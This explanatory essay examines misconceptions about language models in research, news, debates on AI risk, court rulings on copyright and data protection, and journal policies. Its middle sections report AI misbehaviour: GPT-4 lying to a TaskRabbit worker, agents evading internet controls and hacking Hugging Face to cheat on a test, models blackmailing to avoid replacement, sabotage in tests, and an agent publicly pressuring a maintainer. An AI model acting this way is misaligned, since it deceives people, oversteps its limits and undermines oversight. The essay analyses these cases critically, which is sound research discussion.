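One study measured how much writers described technology in human terms. It covered the abstracts of about 602,000 papers in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, the abstracts of about 55,000 papers on language technology, and 13,719 news headlines about papers in the first group. Scores rose over time in both sets of abstracts and were especially high for papers about language models. Journalists' headlines scored higher than researchers' abstracts but showed no significant rise.

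Anthropomorphic wording in research papers continued to become more common after ChatGPT's release. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured the share of abstracts on large language models with at least one sentence scoring above zero for anthropomorphism. It rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They credit human comparisons with inspiring useful methods such as chain-of-thought prompting and don't want to ban such wording, but they argue that researchers rely on these comparisons too much and neglect methods with no human equivalent.

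A high score doesn't prove that the writer has a misconception. One high-scoring example in "AnthroScore" is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". The sentence denies that models think, but it would read naturally with a person as its subject.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. It uses software to label the roles in 49,120 sentences that mention AI, such as who is speaking or thinking. Sentences with AI in a human-like role increased from 190 to 1,011, but their share of the sentences that mention AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33% because coverage of AI grew even faster. In these articles, the number of such sentences fits Lin's claim that coverage shifted toward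 human-like descriptions after ChatGPT, but their share does not.

Much of the fall comes from a cliché about image generators, such as what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences were of this kind. Without them, the share falls only from about 2.5% to 2.2%, which could be due to chance. The labels also depend on who assigns them. Two people, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, sorted samples of the sentences by how human-like they made AI sound, and agreed on only about 60 to 65%. The computer scientist was more likely to see an ordinary technical term where the social scientist saw a human comparison.

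Zhou and colleagues used AnthroScore on their health material and found that the wording in all five channels mostly didn't describe language models as human. TikTok and Reddit varied most, with some posts about a "ChatGPT therapist" or a chatbot that cares. Studies that quote only the striking examples can make humanizing language seem more common than it is.

The public's comparisons for AI became more human-like over time. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" over 12 months in 2023 and 2024. According to AIhub, they collected more than 12,000 metaphors and sorted them into 20 main types, with tool, brain and thief the most common. According to slides from a Stanford University lecture, the answers also included "search engine" and "library", and perceived human-likeness rose by 34%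 and warmth by 41%. But perceived competence fell by 8%, according to Fortune (2025).

News wording probably isn't the whole reason, since the share of news sentences with human-like wording had not risen in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The chatbots themselves may matter more. By 2024 many more Americans had talked with a program that answers in the first person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds.

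### Whether human-like wording changes readers' views

Critics of human-like wording often assume that it changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment on Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. They analyzed the 815 responses from people who passed a reading test.

Four groups each read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and videos. Each text came in two versions with the same content. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement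 of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. The effect of the wording is

(after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, neutral version)

The researchers analyzed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect. When they combined both technologies, the evidence favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, it favored no effect for seven outcomes and was inconclusive for five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether AI will equal human teachers, but with 13 outcomes, one such result could easily be chance.

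Participants also described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Those who had read the text that described language models in human-like terms did not adopt its style. The results were about 18 times as probable if the two versions of the text had the same effect as if their effects differed. This is evidence against the idea that people pick up such wording from a single text and pass it on.

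A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one reading session can change some answers. But the experiment may be less sensitive than this result suggests. The warnings differed from the other texts in content as well as wording, yet they clearly changed only two of the 13 outcomes, so a subtle effect of wording would be much harder to detect.

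The questions were also about AI's effects rather than how it works. A reader could come to believe that a model has thoughts and still expect the same number of job losses. The experiment therefore can't show whether human-like wording causes the misconceptions in the table. One session also can't undo years of exposure, and even the neutral text kept established terms such as "deep learning". Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have an effect their experiment missed.

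Given these results, editing the verbs in news articles probably would not change public opinion quickly. But the results provide little evidence about McDermott's worry that researchers mislead themselves with names they use every day.

### Hype and reassurance

People who write about these errors often explain them by the motives of those who spread them. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* blames the people and companies selling AI for routinely describing their systems as human-like, and the media for letting these sellers set the terms of debate. LaCroix and colleagues add that such descriptions also help researchers appear original, journalists find stories and start-ups attract investors. This kind of publicity predates today's companies. LaCroix and colleagues quote a 1958 New York Times report about a Navy computer that its makers expected to "walk, talk,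 see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

Piper thinks people accept the idea that a chatbot only guesses words because it is reassuring. It lets them dismiss both the industry's promises and the warnings about AI. Piper also thinks journalists underrate AI because they judge it by its writing, which is what they do best. One reader replied that writers are the people most likely to be awed by a machine that writes, and complained of an inbox full of people announcing what a big deal AI is.

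None of these writers measured anyone's motives, and each account explains only some of the misconceptions in the table. Hype could explain why people credit models with reasoning and self-knowledge, and a desire for reassurance could explain why people call models parrots, but neither explains why so many people picture a model as a database.

People's interests don't always lead them to make the claims you would expect, either. AI companies advertise models that reason, but when authors sue them for copying, the companies describe a model as nothing more than "statistical correlations". The authors might be expected to belittle the technology, but they have a reason to stress how much it retains.

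Some errors arise without any motive. Freire and colleagues point out that ordinary grammar suggests an agent. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the program appears where a sentence usually has a speaker. They also describe a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people watched a short, wordless animation of triangles and a circle moving around and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

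## What the errors do to arguments about AI risk

People often use claims about how language models work as premises in arguments about whether AI is dangerous. Two of the four arguments below are reassuring and two are alarming. In each, the first premise is roughly true and the second is false.

| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A language model only produces likely text | Something that only produces text cannot pursue aims or do harm | Warnings about AI acting against people are unfounded |
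| Training rewards a model for high scores | A trained system wants whatever its training rewarded | A capable model will seek reward at people's expense |
| A model that makes threats in a test is playing a role it learned from fiction | Playing a role has no real consequences | The threats don't matter |
| A model says it wants to survive, or acts that way in a test | Its words and actions in a test show what it wants | It wants to survive |

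A conclusion can still be true when a premise is false, so it is worth running each argument again with a better premise.

### Predicting text and doing harm

In The Argument, Piper writes that the word-guessing claim, if true, would justify dismissing warnings that AIs might act independently against human interests. Harper doesn't dismiss those warnings in the sentences Piper quotes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It discusses a test in which GPT-4 needed a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. According to the essay, this is little cause for fear, because chatbots produce statistically likely words and the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight.

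The essay does correct a misleading story told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who spoke on television as if hiring a worker were GPT-4's own idea. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to use TaskRabbit and supplied the account and a false name, which makes the test less alarming. But the likelihood of the words explains only why GPT-4 told this particular lie, and such a lie can still deceive people.

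The second premise would fail even if a model were only a text predictor. In an agent, software carries out the commands the model writes. If the likely continuation of a hacking exercise is a working attack, and the software runs it against a real computer, the damage is the same whether or not the model understands anything.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability that the company ran in July 2026 with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack the platform. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the models discussed on an improvised message board, 93% were among those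 198.

The agents worked for days, tried other methods when one failed, and divided the labor. In a functional sense they pursued a goal, although it grew out of the task they had been given. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether to call this "rogue". The security researcher Alan Woodward said no, because the agent did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said yes, in the sense that its behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that it had developed malicious goals of its own.

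Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. In one run it published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

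Claude hacked three organizations largely because it was mistaken about where it was. Fortune covered this as *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, and it also describes agents at both as having broken out. That is accurate for OpenAI's models, but Claude used an open path, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This correction weakens the case for alarm about escapes, but it doesn't support the argument for calm, because the incident shows that a model can do harm without wanting to escape or having aims of its own.

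Claude Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognizing that it had reached a real company's systems. A newer research model stopped when it realized its target was real, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

A better case for calm is consistent with all of this. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both figures are the company's own, and the second was made in hindsight, but they bear on the right question, which is whether people can control such agents.

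### Reward at people's expense

The second argument rarely appears in this bare form in serious writing about risk. It depends on the misconception, discussed earlier, that reward is by definition a trained model's goal.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published a more careful version in *AI Magazine* in 2022. They consider an advanced agent that plans ahead and has to work out its goal from the rewards it observes. If people reward it for improving something in the world, its past observations fit two possible goals, the improvement and the reward signal itself. They argue that, under several further assumptions, such an agent would interfere with the signal and use whatever resources it could to keep control of it.

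This argument assumes a planner that observes its rewards, though it doesn't treat reward as a goal by definition. A language model trained by the methods described earlier never receives its score as an input, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it. For language models, the correct premise is that training strengthens whatever earned a high score, which may include reasoning about the grader. The evidence on whether this produces reward-seeking is mixed, with a positive result for o3 and a negative one for Olmo 3.

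OpenAI's incident shows how people can get hurt either way. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. Some had read the published paper about the test and believed the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the extra days of hacking did not raise their scores.

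An agent that wanted a high score would act like this, but so would one that wanted to complete the task and treated the grader's rules as the definition of success. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. This is concerning even if the model has no desire for reward. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that training on reward can, but doesn't have to, produce models that harm people in pursuit of a score.

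The right remedy still depends on why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. This should help if the agents had simply learned to persist. But if they were pursuing the score itself, they might learn to stop only when they predict that a grader will reward it.

### The blackmail experiments

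When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published the results of its safety tests. In one test, Claude worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

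In June, Anthropic reported similar results for other companies' models. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These rates come from a scenario that researchers had searched for. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, described trying hundreds of prompts and adding details, such as an unreachable chief executive, that left the model with fewer and fewer alternatives. A 96% rate under those conditions is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that such behavior was "rare and difficult to elicit".

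The press reported many of these limits, though not always prominently. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* has an unqualified headline, but the article explains that Claude could choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) drew on the same research, which included a scenario where models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic itself called that setup "extremely contrived".

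Some retellings were wrong. In the blackmail test, the researchers had given the model access to the emails, but Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to".

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, went to the other extreme. He said in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* that the researchers had changed the prompt more than 200 times to get the result they wanted, and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming. He also said that nobody had seen such behavior outside tests.

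Sacks is right that the long search matters, because it means we can't use the rates to estimate how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. But prompts developed on Claude also worked, unchanged, on models from four other companies, so the behavior is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Critics also pointed to the line about the model's goals. One reported that the self-preservation depended on that line, while Lynch replied that the behavior persisted without it. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, collects both claims.

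The best test of the research came from a hostile critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, who called it "deeply, offensively unserious", partly because the scenarios were unrealistic and partly because a model might have legitimate reasons to object to its replacement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that nobody would want Claude to commit blackmail in an unrealistic scenario either. Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenarios to be closer to real use and to remove those reasons. Claude Opus 4 still very often schemed to preserve itself, and nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original results.

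Evaluations can also be more or less contrived. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act as an agent, so that researchers can compare test prompts with the ones businesses write.

### Role-play as an explanation

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds gave the best-known account of role-play by chatbots in a 2023 *Nature* paper. They describe a chatbot as playing a character that fits the conversation so far, while keeping many possible characters open. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model that says it has thought of an object hasn't necessarily settled on one. If the user regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. Similarly, a chatbot threatened with shutdown can play a character who fights back, because its training text contains many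 such characters.

The account by Shanahan and his co-authors supports the first premise of the argument but contradicts the second. They warn that an agent acting out a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who really felt threatened.

Anthropic now explains the blackmail in much the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats and didn't cover agents with tools. The model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its pretraining text about how AIs behave. In a related test of sabotage, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from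 65% to 19%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. They showed that adding stories about well-behaved AI helps, but they would have had to train a model without the stories about evil AI to show that those stories caused the problem.

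Claude blackmailed someone 55% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that the scenario was a test. This fits poorly with the idea that the model is only playing along with a story. However, a character in a story also believes that events are real, and the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote instead of assigning its beliefs at random.

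A later experiment found no such gap. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional research project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote that the scenario might be a test and in 4 of the other 8. Ten of the 12 models tested never did it, though Lynch and colleagues warn that their search may have missed setups that would have led those models to do so.

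They also cite a real incident that counts against Sacks's claim about behavior outside tests. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking the volunteer to pressure them into changing their mind. This was an attempt at coercion, though not blackmail to avoid shutdown, and no researcher had spent hundreds of prompts producing it.

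Role-play may well explain the threats, but it doesn't make them harmless. This explanation weakens the claim in Salib's title that AI acts "to save itself". It is also encouraging in one respect, because developers can change the characters a model has learned to play.

### The will to survive

The simplest version of the fourth argument assumes that what a model writes about itself is true. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published a conversation in which the company's chatbot LaMDA wrote that it was afraid of being turned off, and he concluded that it was sentient. The statement is very weak evidence of a wish to survive, because models' reports about themselves are unreliable and many characters in fiction fear death.

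Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, relies on behavior instead. In a July 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that learned it was going to be replaced and copied itself to another server, and said that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". But according to Quanta Magazine, transcripts of such a test by Apollo Research show that the chatbot had instructions to promote renewable energy "at all cost". A planted email said that the company no longer shared this aim and was therefore replacing the chatbot, and described how the chatbot might copy itself.

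That is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct from Apollo's test. But Hinton told the magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so the correction may be about a different experiment. The correction also doesn't explain the blackmail results, where the instructions were much milder.

Hinton's reply to the magazine is a better argument than the one in his lecture. He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. This argument doesn't depend on a fear of death or on a model's statements about itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't work this way, since someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources or making sure nobody can interfere.

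Mitchell is right that having a goal doesn't automatically lead to an unlimited pursuit of power. But three months after the essay appeared in April 2026, some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This supports the part of Hinton's argument about resources. OpenAI's summary describes no attempt to avoid being shut down, and some agents that found the message board refused to take part, one of them calling the hacking "clearly unethical". So such subgoals can arise, but they aren't inevitable.

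The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further, arguing that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a body that it must constantly maintain. A language model's existence doesn't depend on what it writes, so on this view it cannot care. Mitchell concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs developing a will to live and then deceiving or destroying people, unless somebody tells them to. If Di Paolo is right, AIs won't develop a will to live, but it doesn't follow that they won't deceive or destroy people without being told to. An agent can copy itself or resist shutdown as a step in a task without caring about its existence. Mitchell concedes in the same essay that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it was only role-playing.

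### Do the errors cause the opinions?

Piper similarly notes that someone who gives up the next-word claim can still believe that AI will never develop a will that could turn against people, or can start calling members of Congress to demand action. One of Piper's readers complained about writers who treat the failure of the "stochastic parrot" idea as proof that superintelligence is five to ten years away.

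Nobody knows how much these errors shape people's views on risk. Surveys provide only correlations, such as Field's finding that experts who expect AIs to remain tools also tend to think the risks are overstated. A person might dismiss the risks after reading that a model only guesses words, or might repeat that claim because they had already dismissed them. Similarly, a person might start to worry after hearing that a chatbot wants to live, or might believe it because they were already worried.

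The experiments described earlier don't settle this either. Field gave people arguments about risk, and Hou and colleagues varied the wording of a text, but neither corrected a specific mistake about how models work. A better test would correct one misconception in a randomly chosen group, check some weeks later that the correction had lasted, and compare the group's views on risk with those of the other participants. If the errors are mostly justifications for opinions people already hold, correcting them will change people's arguments more than their conclusions.

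## What the errors do to court rulings and rules

Court records sometimes show what a person believed about a chatbot and what they did as a result, which surveys cannot. The clearest example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who had used it told the judge that he thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and hadn't realized it could invent cases. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it was, and he believed it. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

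Other courts responded by ordering lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin observes that some of these orders regulate "AI use" in general instead of the danger of fabricated sources. Such an order can cover a lawyer who only used a chatbot to correct grammar.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot on the airline's website misinformed a passenger. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which would require it to be a separate agent. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable because a company is responsible for what it publishes on its website, a reason that does not depend on how chatbots work.

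Copyright judges have had less room to avoid the technical question, since some claimants argue that the weights themselves are an illegal copy.

### Song lyrics in GPT-4

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music licensing society. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and that this made the models infringing copies.

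Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, and made sure it did not search the web. The answers contained errors but were clearly recognizable as the lyrics. The court concluded that ChatGPT could not have produced texts this long and complex by chance.

OpenAI replied that a model is not a database and stores no specific training data. It said the weights reflect relationships among all the tokens in the training text, and the probability of a particular sequence arises only when the model processes a prompt. It also objected that the outputs were inconsistent and that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts repeatedly. To show that users can provoke such outputs, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, including 6 × 6 and the surname of a German goalkeeper. Strung together,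 the answers made lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's questions had contained no such clues to the lyrics.

OpenAI was right that a model is not a database. But ChatGPT samples its answers, so inconsistent outputs are weak evidence that the model has not memorized a text.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues that the court relied on fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. A chorus that long might have 35 tokens. At the two bits per token assumed earlier for ordinary text, a model that had never seen the chorus would produce it about once in 2^70, or 10^21, attempts. Choruses are more predictable than most text, but even at one bit per token the chance is about one in 34 billion per attempt, so repeating a prompt a few dozen times would not explain a match.

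The post also argues that a model's potential to reproduce a work does not automatically mean that it stores the work "in a relevant sense". Relevance here depends on the law. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or with a device. An MP3 file counts, although it discards much of the original sound. The Munich judges also compared the weights to a type of JPEG file in which the information is scattered, and held that nobody has to identify a separate record of the lyrics.

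The judges expressly left open how memorization works in detail. They held that it didn't matter whether memorization was called storing or described in OpenAI's terms, as long as the lyrics could be reproduced from the model. The ruling therefore rests on a legal definition and a finding about what the models could do. A judge who accepted OpenAI's technical description in full could have reached the same result.

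The technical description mattered more when the court considered an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to extract information such as patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data. But it held that the exception does not cover memorized lyrics, because training had put the works themselves into the model and not just information about them.

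The court overstated its evidence when it wrote that the lyrics had gone into the weights "completely", because the outputs contained changes. Finding that the models had retained recognizable passages would probably have been enough. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all, which would affect far more than nine songs.

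### A different question about an image model

A week earlier, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had ruled in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) at the High Court in London. Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

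The two judgments answer different technical questions, because Getty hadn't argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed copyright, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of a connection to the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts involved, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. By the end, Getty was not trying to prove that anyone could recover particular photographs from the weights.

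The decision then depended on what English law means by an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the statute. She also accepted that making the weights available for download in the UK counted as importing them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she held that an article that stores no copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it, even if its makers used the work to produce it.

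Developers train Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to pictures and having the model estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes its estimate step by step, rather than predicting tokens. The case is still relevant to language models because training adjusts the weights to fit examples in both kinds of model, and both raise the same legal question of whether weights can be a copy.

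Image models can memorize too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. The judge's finding may well be correct for the evidence before her, but it doesn't establish that image models never store copies, let alone that language models don't. Her contrast between storing works and learning patterns would also be misleading as a general description, because if training leaves a model likely to produce a song word for word, the song is one of the patterns it has learned.

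### Appeals and later cases

Neither judgment is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, and the same firm's *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists one in the London case.

In July 2026 the Munich court extended its approach to music, ruling largely for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), bars Suno from storing six musical works, one of them only a chorus, in its model's weights in Germany. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court again held that the text and data mining exception does not cover memorized works. According to CMS, the judgment is not yet final.

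| Case | System | Main argument about the weights | Ruling on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Language models | Simple questions bring out the lyrics, so the model contains them | Infringing copy |
| Getty v Stability AI | Diffusion model for images | Making the weights would have infringed copyright in the UK | No infringing copy |
| GEMA v Suno | Transformer and diffusion model for music | The model has memorized the songs | Infringing copy |

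The claimants' arguments and the national definitions of a copy help explain why the Munich and London courts reached different results. The difference between text and images does not explain it, because Suno's software includes a diffusion model.

The evidence against Suno also shows why the number of attempts matters. GEMA's side entered each song's original lyrics, title and style, and the software returned two recordings per prompt. It used the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", which would give 352 recordings, but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA acknowledged choosing the output that showed the infringement most plainly. An output chosen this way from 352 recordings shows what the software can produce, but doesn't show what it usually produces. The number of attempts hardly matters for lyrics, because a long exact match is so unlikely to occur by chance. Melodies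 can resemble each other by chance, so a match among eight recordings is much stronger evidence than one among hundreds.

The claim that a model only predicts the next word has reached the EU Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over answers from Gemini that drew on its news articles. According to REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, the Hungarian court hearing the case asked the EU court, among other things, whether it matters that a chatbot merely predicts the next word from observed patterns. This should not affect whether an answer is a copy, because a chatbot also produces a memorized song one predicted token at a time. The Munich court had already said that storage as mere probabilities makes no difference.

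Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, distinguished the model from the product. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he concluded that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Gemini had presumably fetched them from the web when users asked about the news. According to the court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised that such retrieval can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances and that the court should reject the questions about training as inadmissible.

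According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar thinks the text and data mining exception usually permits training on protected works, but not on material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion does not bind the court.

In June 2025, two American judges disagreed about whether training a language model is comparable to teaching children to write. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup likened authors' complaint about competing AI-written books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching children does not create a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. His objection concerned the effect on the market, not how a model learns. Both judges still sided with the company on whether training on the authors' books was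 fair use, Chhabria largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm.

### Personal data in the weights

European data protection authorities have also disagreed about what a model contains. In July 2024 the authority in Hamburg published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which leaves no record about an individual. If so, keeping a model on a server is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand that a company correct or erase something in the weights. Under Hamburg's view, people would still keep their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, and developers would still have to train lawfully.

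The argument that individual tokens contain no personal information would apply equally to the individual letters in a medical file, yet the file as a whole does contain it. EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which covers more than text a model can repeat word for word. When Claude answers from its weights that Michael Jordan played basketball, it has retained a fact about him, even if it hasn't memorized any sentence that says so. A test for copied passages suits copyright, but it would miss facts retained in this way.

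Hamburg also made a better argument, which doesn't depend on tokens. Under EU law, a person counts as identifiable only if they can be identified by means that people are reasonably likely to use, and Hamburg argued that extracting training data from a model might take disproportionate effort. That may be true of an obscure person's address that appeared once in the training text, but the argument is hard to apply to a celebrity's profession, which anyone can get by asking the model.

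The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not.

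This fits the technical evidence better, because what models retain varies greatly between models and texts. It also replaces a dispute about the nature of models with a question researchers can at least partly settle by measurement. But the Board didn't say how low a probability must be to count as insignificant, so two authorities could disagree about the same test results.

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case not about AI, that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one organization but not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people. The ruling gives some support to Hamburg's argument about effort but none to its argument about tokens.

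The disagreement could affect what a real person can demand when a model repeatedly states that they committed a crime. On Hamburg's view, they can ask the company to stop the output but have no claim about the weights. The Board's view may allow such a claim if the model turns out to contain personal data. That claim could be hard to enforce, since OpenAI told the Munich court that current methods cannot make a trained model unlearn specific content.

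### What journals tell authors

Scientific publishers' rules on AI apply to many more people. Lin compared the policies of the publisher SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood on April 1, 2026, with a list of common misconceptions. Lin agrees with the policies' emphasis on disclosure, checking citations and confidentiality, but objects to some of the reasons they give.

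Some of these objections are too strict. APS warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this warning ignores tools and retrieval and encourages people to see models as mere text-spinners. But models do generate such content, including in products with web search. Readers would naturally conclude that authors should check the text, which is correct, so the warning doesn't meet Lin's own test for a misconception.

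The APA cautions that "the organization which runs the generative AI will likely have access" to whatever an author enters. Lin objects that this treats very different products as if they carried the same risk. A model running on the author's own computer, for instance, may send nothing to anyone. Still, the APA wrote "likely", and it attributed the risk to the organization rather than to the model's weights, which is usually right for online chatbots.

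Lin has a stronger case against SAGE and APS for stating that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The claim is sweeping and disputed, and the policies don't need it. A journal can require human authors to take responsibility for a paper whether or not a model can think critically. If a model later performs well on some critical-thinking task, such as finding errors in proofs, the stated reason for the rule weakens, although the rule may still be sensible.

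The audit covers selected phrases from three organizations, so it can't show how common such wording is. It also doesn't show that the wording changed any decision about a manuscript.

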